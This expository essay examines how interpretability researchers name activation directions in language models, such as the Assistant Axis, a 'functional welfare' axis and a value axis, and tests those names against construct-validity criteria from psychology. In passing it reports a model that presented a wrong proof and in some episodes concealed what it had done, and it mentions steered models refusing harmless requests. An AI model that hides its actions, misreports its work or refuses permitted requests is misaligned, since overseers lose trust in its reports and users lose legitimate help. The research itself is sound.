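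These results support the name because they show that the direction affects whether a model keeps its default identity, which correlations between components can't show. They give no reason to prefer the difference of means to PC1, since steering along PC1 had similar effects in the same three models. The direction could also still mix identity with something else.

Writing style is the most obvious alternative interpretation of the axis. Steering strongly away from the Assistant often produced mystical, poetic prose, whatever the question. Yoo and colleagues examined which words each language's axis makes Qwen more likely to produce. In 26 of the 31 languages, the best match for the Assistant end was "recommendations" or "policies", while Chinese literary terms dominated the other end. "Practical versus literary" would describe these words at least as well as "Assistant versus role-playing".

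The far end also lacks a character of its own, and the axis's name describes only the Assistant end. When steered toward the far end, Qwen tended to produce invented human lives, Gemma tended to produce nonhuman identities, and Llama produced both equally often. This is unsurprising, because the direction starts from an average of roles as different as a ghost and a lawyer.

The same ambiguity affects "persona drift", the researchers' term for a model's movement away from the Assistant end during a conversation. In simulated conversations, coding kept the models near that end, while therapy and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away. The content of the user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variance in the position of the next response. Position may therefore reflect a change of character, the style that each request calls for, or both. For example, a request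 for a checklist calls for more practical prose than a question about what it is like to be an AI.

The existing role vectors could help show whether the Assistant Axis mainly tracks identity or style. A "fully engineer" vector comes from practical answers by a model that doesn't call itself an AI, and a "somewhat bard" vector comes from more literary answers by a model that does. "Somewhat bard" should lie nearer the Assistant end if the axis mainly tracks identity, and "fully engineer" should if it mainly tracks style. The published lists give only the role names, without marking each vector as "fully" or "somewhat".

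Some later studies use these directions without relying on the name. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar difference of means only as a measurement scale, "not as a canonical or unique" Assistant direction. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) describes the leading components of role space as "exploratory readouts", not established categories of persona.

*ContextEcho* (2026) gives a practical reason for this caution. It examined how Qwen 3 32B changes over long coding sessions, and steered the model back along the published axis. Stronger steering moved the activations steadily towards their usual Assistant position, but the model's measured behaviour did not recover with them.

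## A valence direction tested against rival interpretations

Researchers have also named directions after how well or badly things are going for the model, which is harder to observe than a chatbot's default character. The best-tested example is a difference of means, like the Assistant Axis, rather than a principal component. The same tests apply to a principal component, because they measure what scores along a direction predict and what happens when researchers change those scores, regardless of how researchers found the direction.

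### How psychologists test a name

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how a psychologist can defend the claim that a test measures something nobody observes directly. In their example, scores on test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. If the psychologist claims only that X predicts sweating, the correlation is enough. If the psychologist claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. The two interpretations imply different results in further studies, which can therefore help choose between them. X correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with vocational aims, which favours the anxiety interpretation.

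Cronbach and Meehl called the laws that connect a construct to observations and to other constructs its nomological network. A name for a measure is justified to the extent that the measure behaves as the network predicts, and new evidence can overturn the name. In their hypothetical example, a researcher extracts a large first factor from tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge and similarities, and interprets it as verbal skill. A block puzzle explained entirely in mime then turns out to load strongly on the same factor, so the researcher has to rename it.

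Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguished convergent from discriminant evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different ways of measuring the same thing. Discriminant evidence is the absence of strong correlations with measures of other things. In a 1936 study, a test of "social intelligence" lacked discriminant evidence. Three of its subtests correlated with each other at 0.28 on average, but with subtests of mental alertness at 0.33, even when the tasks were of different kinds. There was therefore little reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

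Campbell and Fiske also pointed out that every score reflects the measurement method as well as the trait. In a study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. A researcher who had only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest, when the classmates may have given high ratings on everything to the children they liked.

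### The functional welfare axis

In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026), Han, Chalmers and Izmailov used reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour that earns reward more likely, to train several language models in mazes made of emoji chosen to be emotionally neutral. One emoji carried a penalty, another a reward, and ordinary path tiles a very small penalty (*Do bots feel bad?*, 2026). The researchers call these tiles Mold, Gold and Path, though the models never saw these words. For each kind of tile, they took the average activation on routes that ended on it and subtracted the average for the other two.

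Han and colleagues interpret the punishment vector as representing negative functional welfare. By functional welfare they mean the system's own estimate of whether things are going well or badly for it, judged against its goals, and they make no claim about experience. The punishment vector makes words of failure and impossibility more likely, and it aligns with negative emotion concepts. Steering with it produced negative self-reports, refusals, uncertainty and "pathological backtracking", in which a model keeps abandoning its line of reasoning. The reward vector had the opposite effects. The effects also appeared in models without maze training, so Han and colleagues argue that RL uses an axis that already exists.

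The range of effects is good convergent evidence, because refusing a request and describing one's own state are very different kinds of behaviour. Another part of the evidence, that the two vectors are nearly opposite, needs a baseline. If G, M and P are the average activations for the three tiles, the vectors are

v_G = G − (M + P)/2 and v_M = M − (G + P)/2

When the three averages are equally far apart, the cosine between these vectors is −0.5, regardless of what the tiles mean. Han and colleagues' lowest value at any layer is −0.947, well below that. But their average over all layers is only −0.21, so the vectors are "nearly antiparallel" only at some layers.

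*Do bots feel bad?* also reports that the difference between the two vectors has a cosine of only 0.12 with PC1 of a set of emotion vectors, so a direction named welfare and one named valence are about 83 degrees apart. The reward vector fell on the pleasant side of PC1 and the punishment vector on the unpleasant side. However, two nearly opposite vectors will fall on opposite sides of almost any axis, so the only informative part is that the reward vector was the one on the pleasant side, which would happen by chance half the time.

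The name "welfare" may also cover two things that can occur separately. The LessWrong post *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms* distinguishes a model's ability to detect that it is failing from excessive reactions to failure, such as refusing harmless requests. The axis is associated with both, so raising a failing model's position on it might reduce the refusals but also make the model less able to detect its own mistakes.

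Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes a more general alternative to emotional names: vectors named after emotions might track situations, such as having few options left, and correlate with emotions only because people describe such situations in emotional language. One example comes from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The "desperate" vector rose while the model struggled with a proof that could not succeed, then fell when the model settled on a trivial approach. The "satisfied" vector rose as the model presented a proof that was wrong. Peiris thinks satisfaction with a wrong answer is odd for an emotion but natural for a representation of finishing a task. But people are often satisfied with wrong proofs, so the episode fits both interpretations. Peiris also proposes a more decisive test, which would measure the emotion vectors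 in episodes where the model concealed what it had done. If they stay flat while features for concealment are active, the emotion vectors do not capture what matters in those episodes.

### One outcome, two histories

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, ran a controlled test of this kind on a direction similar to Han and colleagues' axis. A language model makes 15 moves in an 11-by-11 maze described in text. One emoji tile adds 15 points and another subtracts 15. During each run, an unavoidable wind carries the model to one of these tiles. In half of the runs, a message three steps earlier announces which tile it will be. Every announced run has an unannounced twin with the same maze and wind, so the twins differ only in whether the model is told the tile in advance.

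After the wind, the environment reports the change in score, either as a number (+15 or −15) or in a sentence (the wind added or subtracted fifteen points). When asked, every model could report whether its score had gone up or down. The direction is the average activation after good winds minus the average after bad ones.

Li and colleagues tested the interpretation that this direction shows the valence of the outcome. If so, it should not matter whether the report is a number or a sentence, which is a test of convergent validity. Nor should it matter whether the model had advance notice, which is a test of discriminant validity. They measured how well the direction separated good outcomes from bad ones by the AUROC, the chance that a random good case scores higher than a random bad one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the fraction of the signal that survives a change of conditions is

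(AUROC in the new condition − 0.5) / (AUROC in the original condition − 0.5)

In Qwen3-4B, a direction fitted to unannounced runs with numbers had an AUROC of 0.670 on those runs and 0.648 on runs with sentences, so it kept 87% of its margin above the chance level of 0.5 (0.148/0.170). A direction fitted to announced runs had an AUROC of 0.830 on those runs but only 0.580 on unannounced ones, so it kept 24% of its margin.

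| Model | Kept from numbers to sentences | Kept from announced to unannounced | The same, relative to a direction fitted to unannounced runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.61 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B after maze training | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The contrast between the first two columns of numbers is the main result, but it overstates how much the direction itself changes, because in most of the models outcomes are harder to read in unannounced runs even with a direction fitted to those runs. The last column, calculated from the published AUROCs, adjusts for this by dividing by the signal found with a direction fitted to the unannounced runs. By this measure, a direction fitted to announced runs still captures about half of the available signal in three of the original models, and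 all of it in Gemma, where the signal is weak. History therefore affects both how strongly the activations separate good from bad and which direction separates them, and either effect is evidence against a pure readout of the outcome.

The agreement between numbers and sentences is also less even than it appears from the first column. In the reverse direction, from sentences to numbers, the fraction kept ranges from 0.37 in Gemma to 0.88 in Qwen3-8B.

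Li and colleagues also replayed announced runs of Qwen3-4B with one sentence swapped for the sentence from the run with the opposite outcome, and measured how much of the gap between good and bad outcomes disappeared. On their scale, 0 means no change, 1 means the gap is gone and 2 means it has fully reversed. Swapping the announcement gave 1.09, while swapping the sentence with the landing coordinates gave 0.18. They take this as evidence that the remembered announcement dominates. But these transcripts didn't include the score, so the announcement was the only sentence that identified which tile the wind led to. A direction that tracked the model's belief about the outcome would respond the same way. Swapping the announcement in transcripts that also include the score would separate memory of the announcement from belief about the outcome.

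A valence direction should also relate to other variables as theory predicts (its "nomological network"). For example, it should respond to good and bad news before the event. In Qwen3-4B, the direction separated good from bad as soon as the announcement arrived, and the average gap then grew by 0.15 standard deviations as the wind approached. A curve that discounts future reward by 5% per step fitted this growth better than a constant gap did. At that rate, a reward three steps away counts for about 86% of its full amount. Qwen3-8B and GPT-oss-20B showed the same pattern, but in Gemma the gap shrank.

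### Adding the direction and removing it

Li and colleagues then tested whether the direction affects behaviour. In runs of Qwen3-4B with no announcement, they shifted the activations along it by as much as a bad announcement normally does. This changed 3.8% of the model's moves, while each of eight random directions of the same size changed at most 1%. So the direction has a specific influence on the model's behaviour.

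If adding a direction changes the model's moves, that doesn't show the direction represents valence, because adding one for expected reward, confidence or memory of the announcement should change them too. Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction for refusal. If changing some activations makes a model refuse, researchers have shown that the change causes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that those activations are how the model normally refuses.

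Removing the direction tests more directly whether the model normally relies on it. In announced runs, good and bad news led Qwen3-4B to make different moves 31.3% of the time. This fell only to 30.3% with the direction removed, and was 31.4% with a random direction removed. Most of the announcement's effect must therefore reach the model's moves by another route.

A linear approximation shows how the two tests are related. Suppose that an announcement shifts the activation by Δ, and that the effect of a small shift on the model's choice is g·Δ. If v is the direction, with length 1, and r is the part of Δ at right angles to it, then

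g·Δ = (v·Δ)(g·v) + g·r

Adding the direction to an unannounced run produces only the part of the announcement's effect that the direction carries, and removing it from an announced run leaves only the rest. If the two parts simply added up, the two tests would agree, and they nearly do. Adding the direction changes 3.8% of moves, a little under a tenth of the roughly 41% that a bad announcement changes. Removing it eliminates about 3% of the difference between good and bad news. Both figures suggest that the direction carries a small part of the announcement's effect, even though steering with it has a large effect compared with steering along random directions.

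The two tests can also give conflicting results. Steering can exaggerate a direction's importance, because adding the direction may activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Removal can understate it, because the model may have the same information elsewhere. Li and colleagues removed the direction only at the token where the model chooses a move, and they acknowledge that later layers could recover the removed information from earlier tokens.

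A change in a paper's title reflects the same gap between influence and interpretation. Li and colleagues cite a study of another named direction, by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, as "The Pain Axis: LLMs Represent Self-Directed Harm and Act to Relieve It". A version of *The Pain Axis* (2026) that cites a replication called "Steering, not relief-seeking" has a title ending in "and Act on It". The newer title keeps the claim that the direction affects behaviour but drops the claim that the model is trying to relieve pain.

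### After training in the maze

Han and colleagues' claim is about what RL does, so Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with the maze set-up that Han and colleagues had published, and repeated every test. Before training, the lowest cosine between the reward and punishment vectors was −0.573, close to the −0.5 expected of three averages equally distant from one another. After training, it was −0.948, reproducing the geometry that Han and colleagues had reported.

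The largest change was in how well the direction predicted the points still to come in a run. Li and colleagues calculated these points from the rules of the maze and predicted them with a regression that also included the model's position, the turn number and other measures. The direction's share of the explained variance rose from 0.033 to 0.376. The regression explains only about a quarter of the total variance, so the direction's contribution rose from under 1% of the total to about 10%. Removing the direction at three layers reduced the difference between good and bad news by 2% before training and 19% after.

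Steering became less effective over the same training. The shift that had changed 3.8% of moves now changed 1.0%, because the trained model chose its moves more decisively. Removing the direction showed that the model depended on it more after training, but a researcher who tested only steering might have concluded the opposite.

These changes support part of Han and colleagues' account, since training strengthened the direction's links to reward and behaviour. But they complicate the claim that the axis existed before training. A similar direction was present then, and steering along it worked, but it carried almost no information about future reward, which an estimate of welfare might be expected to reflect. The evidence comes from a single training run. A second run, with a different batch size and schedule, changed the geometry less and raised the direction's share only to 0.088.

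The influence of history shrank but did not disappear. Li and colleagues' direction comes from a binary contrast between good and bad winds, so its failures do not necessarily apply to Han and colleagues' axis. When Li and colleagues extracted a vector with Han and colleagues' procedure at the last token of the prompt, it kept 0.75 of its signal between announced and unannounced runs after training, compared with 0.22 before. At the token where the model gives its move, the vector did not transfer at all.

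### The value axis

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) reports a direction with similar effects under a different name. The researchers used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took the next paragraph the player wrote after working out the rule, and subtracted the average activation before the point where it satisfied the rule from the average after that point. They named the resulting direction after the value function in reinforcement learning, which gives the reward expected from the current state onwards.

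In Qwen3-8B, scores on the axis were higher when the model said its answer to a maths problem was correct, and fell when it began to backtrack. Steering the model towards high value made it backtrack less and write fewer comments in its code. Training the model to prefer a particular word, such as "keyboard", raised that word's score. When the trained model had to use the word in its variable names, it again wrote fewer comments.

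The axis separates text written before the rule is satisfied from text written after, with an AUROC above 0.95 on rules that Jiang and colleagues had not used to build it. This is weaker evidence for the name than the results on maths and code. The "after" text always comes later in its paragraph, so a direction that tracked position in the paragraph could also do well on this test. Position would not explain the maths and code results.

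Jiang and colleagues describe Han and colleagues' axis as related to their own because steering along either one changes backtracking and stated confidence. They do not report a cosine between the two axes or test them side by side, and Li and colleagues do not test the value axis. "Welfare" and "value" may therefore be names for the same direction or for two directions that share some effects.

A second direction in Jiang and colleagues' appendix shows why two directions with shared effects may still need different names. They built this "boundary" axis from the same conversations by comparing paragraphs before and after the first positive feedback. Either it or the value axis could reasonably have been called "value" before they tested both on a list of options in the user's prompt. The model chose an option 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%, when they added the boundary axis to it, but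 adding the value axis did not make the model choose it more often. They interpret the boundary axis as how good something is, and the value axis as the model's confidence in its own course.

To compare welfare with value, researchers would need to extract both directions from one model. If a and b are the two directions, each with length 1, they could steer with the part of b that a does not contain:

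b′ = b − (a·b)a

If b′ has little effect, the two names probably describe the same influence on the model. It would also help to test situations in which the names predict different scores. For example, just after a good wind in Li and colleagues' maze, things have gone well for the model, but the points it has already received don't add to its expected future reward. A welfare direction should score high then, but a direction for future reward need not.

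Researchers also use one name for several directions. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) names the first component of nine emotion averages "valence" and reports that it is almost at right angles to directions built from pairs of opposites for the same concepts, with an average absolute cosine of 0.038. As with truth directions, correlating the directions' scores on the same texts would be a better comparison than the cosine.

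### Defining the concept before testing its effects

In all these tests, researchers assume they know what they mean by valence, welfare or value. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán raised this problem with asking whether obesity causes death. Exercise, surgery and illness all reduce weight but affect survival differently, so the question has no single answer until someone specifies how weight would change. Asking whether valence causes refusal likewise requires specifying how valence would change. Researchers can specify exactly which direction they add to the activations, but that does not show that adding it changes only valence.

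Cronbach and Meehl describe what happens when researchers skip this step. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks on others and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and convince the first that it doesn't. Li and colleagues' verdict depends on a definition in the same way:

| What the direction might show | Numbers and sentences give the same reading | Advance notice makes no difference | It predicts future points |
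|---|---|---|---|
| Valence of the outcome | yes | yes | not necessarily |
| Valence relative to expectations | yes | no | not necessarily |
| Expected future reward | yes | yes, once the wind has passed | yes |
| *Found before maze training* | mostly | no | barely |
| *Found after maze training* | mostly | no, but the difference is smaller | yes, in one run |

Before training, the results fit the second row best, and Li and colleagues accept that a state shaped by expectations is compatible with their data. But the results also count against a simple version of that idea, in which surprise makes good and bad outcomes matter more. Unannounced winds should then produce the clearer signal, but announced winds did in every model except GPT-oss-20B.

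Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends that researchers write down the network of expected relations before they build a test. He would start from networks developed for people, so that words such as "reasoning" keep their ordinary meaning, and revise them where models differ. Borsboom holds the stricter view that a test is valid only if the construct exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben prefers the network approach because researchers have so far found mechanisms in language models mostly for narrow behaviours.

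Testing can start before a definition is final. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature, which began as a vague idea based on how hot things feel. People trusted the thermometer partly because its readings agreed with touch, then found that it was more regular than touch. For instance, it gave nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. Scientists eventually used it to correct the sense of heat that had first justified it. Human ratings of valence could similarly serve as the first check on a direction in a network, but no such direction has yet proved regular enough to justify overruling them.
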